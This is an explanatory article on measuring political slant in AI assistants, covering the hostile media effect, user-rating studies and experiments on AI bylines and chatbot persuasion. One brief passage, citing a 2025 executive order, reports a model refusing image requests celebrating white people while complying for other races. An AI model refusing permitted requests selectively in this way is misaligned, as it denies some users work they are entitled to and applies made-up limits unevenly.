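# Measuring political bias in AI assistants when partisans see neutral content as biased

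## What is political slant in an AI assistant, and why ask users about it?

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answers people's questions in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt. The company that sells the assistant then trains the model further on examples of good and bad replies, adds standing instructions, and often lets the product search the web or draw on earlier conversations. Political slant can enter at any of these stages, on purpose or by accident.

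Political slant is a systematic tilt of an assistant's answers toward one party, group or ideology, relative to a stated standard. The tilt has to be systematic because an assistant rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so one lopsided answer may be chance. The standard has to be stated because an answer can only lean relative to something, such as equal space for each side, the weight of expert evidence or the views of the average voter.

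Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The assistant might just answer yes, a position that is easy to spot. It might decline to take sides but spend four sentences on workers' incomes and one on job losses, or leave the job losses out. It might write "living wage" where an opponent would write "wage mandate". Refusals can also be slanted, if the assistant will draft a speech for the increase but not one against it. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump's order on government AI, cites a similar case in which a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied when the request concerned other races.

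Open advocacy seems to be rare in at least one current product, ChatGPT. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 users ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Two language models scored 576 answers to requests for voting advice and found an outright recommendation in only two of them. But when ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly toward that user's own party, which a check for endorsements alone would have missed. In these preliminary results, the lean appeared to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

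### Slant, perceived slant and influence

People use "bias" to mean three things. Slant is a property of the answers. Perceived slant is the direction and degree of tilt that a person reports seeing in an answer. Influence is the change that an answer makes in a reader's opinions. Any of these can vary without the others.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that separates them rather well. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control brings the benefits its supporters expect. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data skewed toward the other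 party. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% drop in persuasion. The warnings, which were a few sentences long, also raised the share of people in both parties who afterwards called ChatGPT biased against their side. The researchers used the same model and instructions throughout, but the conversations differed somewhat because participants who had seen the stronger warning wrote and argued more.

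Influence does not prove slant either, because a correct answer can change someone's mind without favouring a party. ChatGPT talked people out of errors that suit the left and ones that suit the right.

If the three can differ, a study has to show which of them it has measured. A measure is valid if it tracks what the people using it say it measures. A thermometer hung in direct sun gives steady but inaccurate readings of the air temperature. A bias rating needs little defence as a measure of perceived slant, because the researcher wants to know what people see and asks them. To use the same rating as a measure of slant itself, the researcher must also argue that readers' reports follow the text closely enough to stand in for it. Adding raters doesn't establish this, because even ten thousand raters will give a very precise average that still contains any error they share.

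The usual threat to validity here is a confound, a second cause that could produce the same result. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that, among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT's answers may lean left, or, as the researchers suggest, Republicans may have spent months hearing about "woke AI" from politicians and right-wing media. Either cause, or a mixture of the two, would produce that gap.

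Random assignment deals with this when an experimenter can assign the suspected cause. DiGiuseppe and Robison fault an earlier study for measuring people's beliefs about AI neutrality without manipulating them, since people who think chatbots are neutral may differ from sceptics in other ways that also make them easier to persuade. They avoided the problem by assigning the warnings at random. But an experimenter can't assign a rater's politics, which is the first confound to worry about in ratings of political bias.

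### Why measurement matters now

Only 8% of American adults use AI chatbots for election information, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Pew surveyed 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October 2026, according to a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

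Estimates are higher when surveys ask broader questions. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports that about two in ten adults had got political information from a chatbot in the previous week, based on an October 2025 survey of 2,954 people. Only a third of those users said they had used the chatbot to find information about politics. That is roughly 7% of adults, close to Pew's figure, which suggests that much of the exposure is incidental. The highest estimate comes from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, in which 40% had used AI for election-related information.

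Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". According to the text in the Federal Register, "truth-seeking" means accuracy, objectivity and open acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means nonpartisan tools, and it forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not cover private sales. Its test of intent is difficult for anyone measuring slant to apply, because an answer can be slanted unintentionally and raters cannot tell from the answer what the developer intended.

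Guidance followed on 11 December 2025. The Washington Examiner, in *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, reported that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had directed vendors to measure and disclose political bias. That is stronger than the memo itself. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor:

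- an acceptable use policy
- a technical summary of the model, system or data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

The results of bias tests are on a separate list of "enhanced" information, which an agency may request if its planned use calls for it. Vought, who directs OMB, gives one example of a test method, which uses pairs of prompts on political topics. He sets no passing score and does not define bias beyond the two principles.

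So the only compulsory check on outputs is a complaints channel, and a general inbox meets that requirement. This is a weak way of asking users about bias, since it collects reports only from people annoyed enough to write in. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In late 2026 the departments were carrying out the memo in different ways. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told acquisition leaders on 20 October that compliance was mandatory and supplied template language for solicitations and contracts.

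The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its wording that same month. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared from the agency's contract clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs. The government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. According to the law firm Wiley's note *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to come.

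A vendor could therefore face user complaints under one document and machine scoring under another. Nothing guarantees that the two would agree.

### The case for asking users

In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall argues that ordinary Americans should judge whether AI assistants are politically slanted. His essay draws on a study with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which members of the public rated assistants' answers for slant. He argues that contested political questions have no ground truth, or independent standard, against which to check a measurement. A researcher can still show the answers to a representative sample, ask whether they seem slanted and in which direction, and average the replies. Users also decide whether to trust an assistant on politics based on what they perceive.

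Hall also criticizes self-assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies of their assistants' political bias, and both used their own models to do the scoring. He argues that a model that picked up a slant in training may be unable to detect it, and that the public has little reason to believe a company's assessment of itself.

If half the country believes an assistant favors the other side, its maker has a problem whatever the answers contain. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their stronger warning lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to have such a conversation again. That trust is already low. In Shin's survey, only 12% said they trusted chatbots for political information most of the time or more, and over half said they almost never did. Trust in chatbots did not yet differ by party. About one in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents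 trusted them, whereas more than half of Democrats and about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media. If trust in chatbots splits the same way, Democrats and Republicans could come to rate their bias differently even if the answers stay the same.

All of this supports user ratings as a measure of perceived slant, but Hall's case for them as a measure of slant itself is weaker. The objection to self-grading is about who runs the test, so an independent laboratory could meet it without consulting users. He also reports that AI scores often differ from the public's perceptions, but that counts against the AI scores only if the public's perceptions are already the standard. A ground truth might have made user ratings unnecessary, but without one we also lack the most direct way to check whether the ratings are accurate.

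### One answer, two complaints

In an invented example of the difficulty, a user asks an assistant whether states should require photo identification at the polls, and it replies: "Supporters argue that ID laws deter fraud and raise confidence in elections, and polls show that most Americans favour them. Opponents argue that voter impersonation is very rare and that some eligible voters, more often poor or elderly people, have no accepted ID. Studies have generally found small effects on turnout."

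A Democrat who reads this answer thinks it favours Republicans. She thinks it puts fraud first as though it were a current problem, treats the laws' popularity as a justification for them, and dismisses the people who couldn't vote in the last sentence. She rates it +2 on a scale from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). A Republican rates the same answer −2. He objects that it leaves the claim that impersonation is very rare unchallenged, mentions no people except poor or elderly voters without papers, and omits how often Americans show ID for other things.

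Their average is zero, which looks neutral, only because there is one rater from each party. Suppose a hundred people rate the same answer, each scoring it as the rater from their party did. If 60 are Republicans and 40 are Democrats, the average is −0.4 and the assistant appears to lean left. If the proportions are reversed, the average is +0.4 and the assistant appears to lean right.

The two scores would look the same whether or not the answer is slanted. The answer may be even-handed, with both complaints coming from the readers' loyalties, a pattern that psychologists studying news coverage call the hostile media effect. Or it may tilt a little, in which case one reader has noticed something real and the other has not.

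## What is the hostile media effect, and how large is it?

The hostile media effect is the tendency of opposing partisans to see the same even-handed content as biased against their own side. In 1980, for example, two readers wrote to *Time* magazine about the same profile of Ronald Reagan. One called it a hatchet job, and the other asked why the magazine hadn't just endorsed him.

Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, quote these letters but warn against reading much into them. News organisations are sometimes biased, some people complain only to get better treatment next time, and readers who are content with the coverage seldom write. Vallone and his colleagues therefore showed the same coverage to committed people on both sides of a conflict.

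### The Beirut study

In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces moved into the west of the city. American television news spent much of the next week on how far Israel was to blame. Vallone and colleagues recruited 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. Some came from introductory psychology classes, and others were recruited from pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. Before watching anything in the study, the pro-Israeli students on average assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

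Everyone watched the same 36-minute tape of six segments from ABC, CBS and NBC news, then filled in a questionnaire. For the main question, they rated the programmes' treatment of Israel from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair and impartial.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 to 9, 5 is fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
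| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 anti-Israel, 9 pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

The two partisan groups were 3.8 points apart, on opposite sides of the midpoint. Both watched the same tape, so the gap must come from the viewers. The result does not show which group was closer to the truth. Nor does it show that the tape was even-handed, since the neutral students also thought it leaned against Israel.

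Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more hostile bias. Among the pro-Israeli students, self-rated knowledge correlated at .31 with perceived bias against Israel. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Among the pro-Arab students, it correlated at .41 with perceived bias in Israel's favour. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know a lot about a dispute notice more of what a broadcast leaves out. Knowledge predicted perceived bias better than emotional involvement did, but they couldn't fully separate the two because students who rated themselves high on one usually did so on the other. They had also written a 16-question factual quiz, but mostly set it aside because of disputes over the right answers. The correlations are discouraging for anyone who hopes to get unbiased ratings by hiring well-informed raters.

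Vallone and colleagues got their famous result under conditions they had picked to bring the effect out, after mixed results in their earlier work. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, they telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants felt strongly about either man, and the campaign was over. The researchers then looked for an issue with "fiercer and more enduring partisanship" and chose the Beirut massacre.

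### Different standards or different perceptions

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. In the first, the two sides agree on what the programme showed but apply different standards of fairness. Someone who believes that nearly all the good evidence supports her side will think an even split is unfair, because she thinks an accurate report would be lopsided. In the second, the two sides perceive or remember different content, and each believes the programme emphasised the other side's case more.

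If the Democrat and the Republican apply different standards to the invented answer about photo identification at the polls, they agree that it gives supporters and opponents one sentence each. But the Republican thinks the opponents' argument deserved less space, and the Democrat thinks it deserved more. If they instead perceive different content, they disagree about what the answer said. An hour later, the Republican mainly recalls the line about impersonation being very rare, while the Democrat mainly recalls the line about the laws' popularity.

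The Beirut questionnaire contains evidence for both explanations. Pro-Arab students thought that favourable references to Israel clearly outnumbered unfavourable ones, and pro-Israeli students thought the reverse, by a wider margin. Vallone and colleagues were more impressed by the predictions about neutral viewers. Each group expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side, although partisans would presumably like to believe that such viewers will come to agree with them. A difference in standards alone can't easily explain that expectation.

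To test whether perception explained the whole gap in perceived bias, the researchers compared the groups again while statistically holding constant the content that each student reported. A large gap remained, so students who reported the same mix of favourable and unfavourable references still disagreed about whether that mix was fair. This test may overstate the role of standards, because the students' percentages were rough guesses made after half an hour of television, and adjusting for a rough guess leaves part of the perceptual difference uncorrected.

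Later researchers divided the second mechanism into selective recall and selective categorisation. In selective recall, partisans remember hostile passages better than friendly ones. In selective categorisation, both sides remember the same passages but classify them differently, so one side sees a sentence as neutral background while the other sees it as favouring its opponents. According to Feldman's chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, early studies supported the different standards explanation, but selective categorisation had the most support in more stringent tests by Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart, and by Reid.

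Anyone measuring slant needs a different remedy for each mechanism. Rereading an answer can correct a rater's memory of it, but it won't settle a disagreement about what a fair answer would have contained.

Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, tested something close to the first remedy by having 102 Americans read a *New York Times* report of a knife attack on Israelis. They saw less bias when they rated specific features, such as the wording, the headline or missing information, with the article in front of them than when they rated its overall fairness without it. Asking for the overall rating first also raised later ratings of bias in the specific features. Because Litovsky changed both the access to the text and the type of question, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. She alone judged whether the article was neutral.

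When participants rated a feature's bias at 6 or more out of 10, she also asked which side it was biased against. On average, 20% answered neither. For the photograph, 59% did, so most of those who rated it as biased apparently just thought it was a poor choice. A survey that only has people rate how biased an answer is would count such complaints as evidence of political slant.

### The pooled estimates

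The Beirut study is one experiment with 95 partisans. Perloff (2015) reviewed three decades of research and describes scores of later experiments and surveys that extended it, covering subjects such as genetically modified food, a strike at the delivery company UPS and global warming.

*The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, pools part of this research, combining 46 effects from 23 studies. Krismer preregistered the thesis, publicly committing to a plan of analysis in advance. In every study, people on both sides of an issue judged specific content on a scale from bias toward one side to bias toward the other.

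Krismer expressed each effect as Hedges' g, which is the gap between the two groups' average ratings, measured in units of the typical spread within a group:

g ≈ (average rating on one side − average rating on the other) ÷ pooled standard deviation

A slight correction then keeps small studies from exaggerating the effect. A positive g means each side saw the content as less friendly to itself than the other side did. The pooled estimate was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93.

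If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.67 puts the average member of one group beyond about 75% of the other group. The ratings of two partisans picked at random, one from each side, would differ in the hostile direction about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a scale from −3 to +3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each party, the parties' average ratings would be one point apart. That is a sizeable gap for a bias survey, but many Democrats and Republicans would still give the same score. The Beirut study's g of 2.24 is the largest in Krismer's set and more than three times the average.

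An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011) pooled 34 studies and found a correlation of about .30 between the side people were on and the bias they saw. Partisanship therefore accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings (.30 squared). With groups of equal size, a correlation of .30 converts to a standardised gap of a little over 0.6, close to Krismer's.

The agreement between the two analyses is somewhat reassuring because they share only 12 studies. Krismer left out 22 of Hansen and Kim's studies for several reasons. Some measured people's views of media coverage in general, so nobody could know what coverage they had in mind. Others measured how much bias people saw but not its direction. Krismer also faults Hansen and Kim's statistics, in particular a regression that did not give larger studies more weight.

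The two analyses differ on whether the effect is larger among people who are more involved, meaning they care more about the issue. Hansen and Kim found that it was, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Krismer found a pooled effect of 0.62 in studies with high involvement and 0.81 in those with low involvement, a gap that chance could easily explain. Only six studies were in the low group, so Krismer could also have missed a real difference.

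But the two meta-analyses defined high involvement differently. Hansen and Kim counted participants as highly involved if researchers had recruited them from groups with a stake in the issue. Krismer counted them as highly involved if researchers had selected them for strong opinions on an earlier questionnaire. Someone can hold an extreme opinion on genetically modified food and hardly ever think about it. Feldman's chapter describes a study by Gunther, Miller and Liebhart in which people who identified with a group tended to see coverage as less favourable, whereas people with extreme attitudes tended to see it as more favourable. If that holds generally, both meta-analyses could be right. The same pattern would also fit the Beirut study, where some of the partisans belonged to campaigning associations, and the failed pilots, where hardly any participants cared about the issue.

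The average effect is of limited use for predicting how people will respond to a new kind of text. Of Krismer's 46 effects, 27 are clearly positive, 18 are statistically indistinguishable from zero and one is clearly negative. About 80% of the variation in the results comes from differences between studies, and less than 8% comes from chance differences in who took part. The interval from 0.42 to 0.93 describes uncertainty about the average, so the result of a new experiment could fall well outside it.

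The average may also be a little high, because Krismer had to exclude an experiment by Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken that did not report enough statistics. Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther describe that experiment's results on coverage of the American abortion debate as weak and inconsistent in *Hostile Media Perceptions* (2002). Krismer found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but cautions that the tests for this are hard to interpret because many of the effects were not the main findings of the original papers.

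Krismer found that the effect shrank by about 0.06 per year of publication. This isn't enough to conclude that partisans have become fairer, because the dataset has no studies between 1985 and 2001, so the unusually large Beirut result strongly affects the trend line.

### Absolute and relative versions

The original claim concerns even-handed content, which is hard to find. Gunther and colleagues therefore introduced the relative hostile media effect in 2001, for content that does lean one way. Both sides may agree on the direction, but the side that the content disfavours sees more bias. Suppose an assistant's answer on the minimum wage favours the Democratic position. On the scale where negative numbers mean that the answer favours Democrats, a Democrat might rate it −0.5 and a Republican −2. They agree that it leans left, but their ratings differ by 1.5 points. *Partisan Differences in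 Opinionated News Perceptions* (Feldman, 2011) found this pattern with opinionated news.

In the absolute version, the two sides disagree about which way the content is biased, as the Stanford students did. Krismer's pooled estimates are 0.83 for the absolute version and 0.35 for the relative one, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Even that difference is partly a product of the method. Krismer sorted the effects by the ratings rather than the content, calling an effect absolute when the two group averages fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Groups that are far apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides, so this sorting alone puts many of the large effects in the absolute category. An "absolute" effect also doesn't guarantee that the content was neutral, because groups that are far enough apart will disagree about the direction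 of a mildly slanted text.

### Source, reach and group identity

In 1979, Ross and Lepper, with Charles Lord, showed that supporters and opponents of capital punishment who read the same mixed evidence each thought it supported their own view. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. It makes the hostile media effect puzzling, because it would lead us to expect people to find support for their side in ambiguous news too, but they see the news as hostile.

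Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, tested whether the effect depends on where a text seems to come from. They gave people on both sides of the debate over genetically modified food identical information, presented as either a news story or a student's essay. Partisans thought the news story was biased against them. The effect disappeared in the essay version, and there was some evidence of biased assimilation. Krismer calculated that the gap between the two sides was 0.81 for the news story and 0.12 for the essay, and the essay's gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

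*Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, from the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, reports that the participants included biotechnology researchers and members of a food cooperative that opposed genetic modification. Neutral readers described the article as fair. Gunther advised journalists not to overreact to partisans' complaints, but added that news can certainly be biased too.

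Gunther and Schmitt's preferred explanation is the size of the audience a text reaches. In their account, people reading a student's essay compare it with their own opinion and look for support, but people reading a national newspaper worry about how it will influence everyone else. Sentences that might seem harmless in the essay then look dangerous in the newspaper. The Stanford students' predictions about neutral viewers fit this account well.

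A newspaper and a student differ in more than audience size, though. Litovsky describes a follow-up experiment that varied the author and the audience separately. Either a student author or a small audience was enough to remove the effect, so reach does not seem to be the whole explanation. Krismer's pooled figures also link wider reach to a larger effect, but the evidence is weak. The effect averaged 0.71 for content with a wide apparent reach and 0.20 for content with a narrow one, but the second figure comes from only three studies, one of which found effects of about 0.5 even with a narrow reach.

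How biased an article seems also depends on which group readers associate with its source. Feldman's chapter describes an experiment by Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois in which Indonesian students read the same article under different newspapers' names. They thought it was biased against Christians when it was attributed to a Muslim newspaper, and against Muslims when it was attributed to a Christian one. In another experiment, by Arpan and Raney, sports fans saw less hostility in a balanced story about their town's team when it appeared in their hometown paper than when it appeared in a rival town's.

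It isn't clear how these labels work. Readers may judge the text by its source instead of reading it carefully, or the label may change how they interpret each sentence. Kaufhold (2024) adds a complication: in a national panel of 1,332 Americans, partisans did not consider Fox News or MSNBC hostile as outlets, but they did find content from the other side hostile.

What people hear about a source also affects how biased they think it is. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to see hostile bias in the news, and Feldman traces this partly to conservative politicians' long-running complaints about liberal media and partly to conversations among like-minded people. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggested much the same explanation for Republicans' views of ChatGPT. If one party reacts more strongly than the other, a panel with equal numbers from each will not cancel out the effect.

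Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, ran two preregistered experiments on source labels, with 817 and 819 Americans. They wrote short, neutral items about real events that both Fox News and CNN had covered, and randomly showed each participant one item under one of the two logos. The items in the first experiment described a police officer killing a civilian or an officer saving one. Those in the second described people protesting against social-distancing orders or people complying with them. Participants rated the coverage on eight qualities, such as fairness and accuracy, and the researchers combined the ratings into a bias score from 0 to 4.

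In three of the four stories, the more conservative participants were, the more bias they saw under the CNN logo relative to the Fox logo. For the protest story, each step to the right on a seven-point political scale shifted that comparison by 0.23 points. That makes a difference of about 1.4 points between the most liberal and the most conservative participants, or a third of the bias scale. The shift per step was 0.20 for the story about compliance and 0.15 for the one about the killing. It was 0.05 for the story about the officer who saved a life, which could be chance, so labels seem to matter less when a story gives people little to argue about.

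These results barely changed when the researchers controlled for participants' opinions of the two networks, measured a few weeks earlier. They conclude that political motivation drives the effect, rather than prior opinions of the source. That conclusion may be too strong, because they could randomly assign the logos but not participants' politics, and a few survey questions won't capture everything a conservative has come to expect from CNN. Their score also doesn't show which way participants thought a story leaned, so a liberal and a conservative who gave a story the same score might have had opposite complaints.

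The logos had much less influence on what people said they would do with the news. For three of the four stories, they had no detectable effect on how willing liberals and conservatives were to share the story on social media, and for the fourth the evidence of an effect was weak.

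## Do partisans see hostile bias in text from AI?

If a CNN or Fox News logo can change how biased a news item seems, the label "written by AI" might too. Researchers have made two opposing predictions about its effect.

The first comes from the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume something is objective because a machine produced it. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski, 2025) traces the idea to the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. In 2001, Sundar and Clifford Nass found that readers thought news was more credible when they believed a machine, rather than a journalist, had selected it. A reader who thinks a computer has no party has less reason to look for hostile intent in what it writes, so the hostile media effect should shrink.

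The second prediction is that people see an assistant as belonging to a political camp and react to it as the sports fans did to a rival town's newspaper. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe reasons for suspicion on both sides. Donald Trump and Elon Musk have complained about "woke" AI. Prominent Democrats have argued that AI reproduces biases against some groups of people, and donations by AI companies and their executives have helped inspire a "QuitGPT" movement on the left. A Democrat and a Republican can therefore each see the same product as belonging to the other side, which would bring back the hostile media effect.

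To test these predictions, a study has to compare the two sides' ratings. Suppose Democrats rate an answer +1 on average and Republicans rate it −1, on a scale from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). The gap is two points. An AI label that moved the averages to +0.5 and −0.5 would halve the gap. A label that moved them to +1.5 and −0.5 would leave the gap at two points, but both sides would see the answer as more favourable to Republicans. Many studies ask how biased a text is but not in which direction, and report one average for all readers, which can fall even if the gap between the two sides stays the same.

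### AI bylines on news

*Algorithmic or Human Source?* (Jia and Liu, 2021) showed 511 Americans 15 headlines about Trump in January 2021, five against him, five neutral and five in his favour. About a third of the participants saw the headlines credited to a staff reporter, about a third to "an automated journalism algorithm", and the rest to both. Their answers to three questions about each headline gave a score from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favour). The comparison below leaves out the joint byline and covers 108 participants who supported Trump and 208 who opposed him.

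| Headlines | Byline | Trump's opponents | Trump's supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | Algorithm | −1.95 | −3.02 | 1.07 |
| Against Trump | Reporter | −1.98 | −2.91 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | Algorithm | 0.51 | −0.37 | 0.88 |
| Neutral | Reporter | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| For Trump | Algorithm | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| For Trump | Reporter | 1.40 | 1.22 | 0.18 |

Under the algorithm's byline, Trump's opponents thought the neutral headlines favoured him and his supporters thought they were against him. This is the original hostile media effect, in text that readers believed a machine had written. (A machine had in fact written the neutral headlines, because Jia and Liu used a language model to rewrite slanted ones.)

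The gap between the two sides was wider with the algorithm byline than with the reporter byline for all three kinds of headline, although the differences were not statistically significant. For neutral headlines, it was 0.40 points wider, and the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The algorithm byline may have widened the gap a lot or hardly at all, but it is unlikely to have narrowed it much.

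Jia and Liu had expected a narrower gap for algorithms because of source credibility, not the machine heuristic. They took the earlier experiments with journalists and students to mean that credible sources provoke a larger effect. Their participants did rate algorithms as less credible than human writers (3.75 out of 7, compared with 4.19), but the gap wasn't smaller for algorithms. When the researchers adjusted for participants' opinions of machine-written news, the wider gap for the algorithm on anti-Trump headlines came close to significance (p = .052). They discuss this as a real difference, which seems too strong a conclusion from one nearly significant result among several tests.

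The study's weak point is its neutral headlines. Jia and Liu called a headline neutral if its average rating in a pre-test of 90 people did not differ significantly from zero. But an average can be near zero because the two sides see opposite biases that cancel out, as in the invented photo ID example. The rewriting also left some headlines garbled, such as "Trump's New HHS Office Will Protect Health Care Workers Who Violate Abortion". A headline gives readers much less to object to than an assistant's full answer does.

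Huh and colleagues used a full article, and their result looks more favorable to the machine heuristic. In September 2022, 408 Americans read a story in the style of *USA Today* on the pros and cons of gun regulation, with three arguments on each side. The researchers repeated the experiment that November with another 789 people. Everyone read the same text, but the byline credited a journalist named Charlie Miller, an AI system named JAMIE, or both.

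The AI byline lowered the average rating of perceived author bias, on a seven-point scale, by 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, or about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. The joint byline had no detectable effect on the average in either experiment. Huh and colleagues suggest that readers may suspect the journalist of picking out the parts of the AI's work that suit him.

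It isn't clear whether the AI byline narrowed the gap. The researchers sorted participants into supporters and opponents of gun regulation but report the byline's effect only for everyone combined. Going by their description, the score may count only bias against a participant's own side, in which case a lower average probably means a narrower gap. But it may instead count bias in either direction, and then the average could fall without the two sides agreeing any more about which way the article leaned.

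The results also fit the machine heuristic poorly because the AI byline lowered perceived bias among people with negative or middling views of AI but had no detectable effect on people with positive views, who should be most ready to believe that a machine is fair. Huh and colleagues suggest that sceptics expected poor work from an AI and were pleasantly surprised. But they describe an attitude scale that runs from 1 for agreement with statements such as "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind" to 7 for disagreement, and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, the pattern is the opposite and supports the heuristic.

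Huh and colleagues also removed about a fifth of their recruits, mainly for failing to identify the author. They had preregistered these exclusions, but removing people after they have seen different bylines can leave groups that are no longer comparable. The exclusions also limit the results to readers who notice a byline.

Other byline experiments had mixed results. Huh and colleagues describe one in which Cloudy, Banks and Bowman showed people a Facebook preview of a neutral headline about abortion. An AI byline strengthened the belief that machines are objective, and people who held that belief more strongly saw less hostile bias. Waddell found that crediting an article to both a journalist and an AI reduced perceived bias but also made the author seem less human, which lowered the article's credibility.

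*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) reports an experiment on political news by human and AI journalists. People trusted the human journalists more but thought the AI journalists were less biased. Trust and perceived bias therefore don't always move together, so a survey question about one can't replace a question about the other. These are average ratings, however, and don't establish that the AI label reduced disagreement between left and right. People also found the story and the outlet less credible when their politics were further from the outlet's.

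So the AI label sometimes lowers the average bias people report. Of these experiments, only Jia and Liu's has separate figures for each side, and in their data the label did not reduce the disagreement. Also, neither JAMIE nor the unnamed algorithm had an owner anyone had heard of, whereas readers know much more about ChatGPT and Grok, including who runs the companies behind them.

### Chatbots that seem to take sides

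People can associate a chatbot with a country as well as a party. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) tests whether hostile media perceptions extend to chatbots that correct geopolitically framed climate misinformation in China. The experiment varies whether the AI is foreign or domestic and whether it discloses its evidence, and includes a control group. This design can separate distrust of a foreign source from dissatisfaction with an unsupported claim. However, an audit of political slant requires comparing how two opposing groups respond to the same source, and this experiment compares how people in one country respond to two sources.

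DiGiuseppe and Robison tested both parties in December 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of mistaken economic beliefs, and some participants first read a warning that it leaned toward the other party. Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while Democrats read that it contained a lot of right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites.

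The stronger warning added facts about Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party. The researchers used only true information but showed each party a different selection of it.

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%), and the lighter warning reduced it by 23%. The share of people who gave up their mistaken belief altogether fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the stronger one. A third message told people that AI systems can be biased but didn't mention a direction, and it had almost no effect on persuasion. People apparently discounted what ChatGPT told them when they thought it was biased against their own side, but not when they heard only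 that it might be biased.

After the conversation, participants rated ChatGPT on a five-point scale from strong left-wing to strong right-wing bias. The warnings moved the two parties' ratings in opposite directions, which a single shift in ChatGPT's own slant couldn't explain. Everyone talked to the same model, GPT-4.1, and participants were randomly assigned to see a warning or not, so the warnings must have changed how they perceived the model's slant rather than the slant itself.

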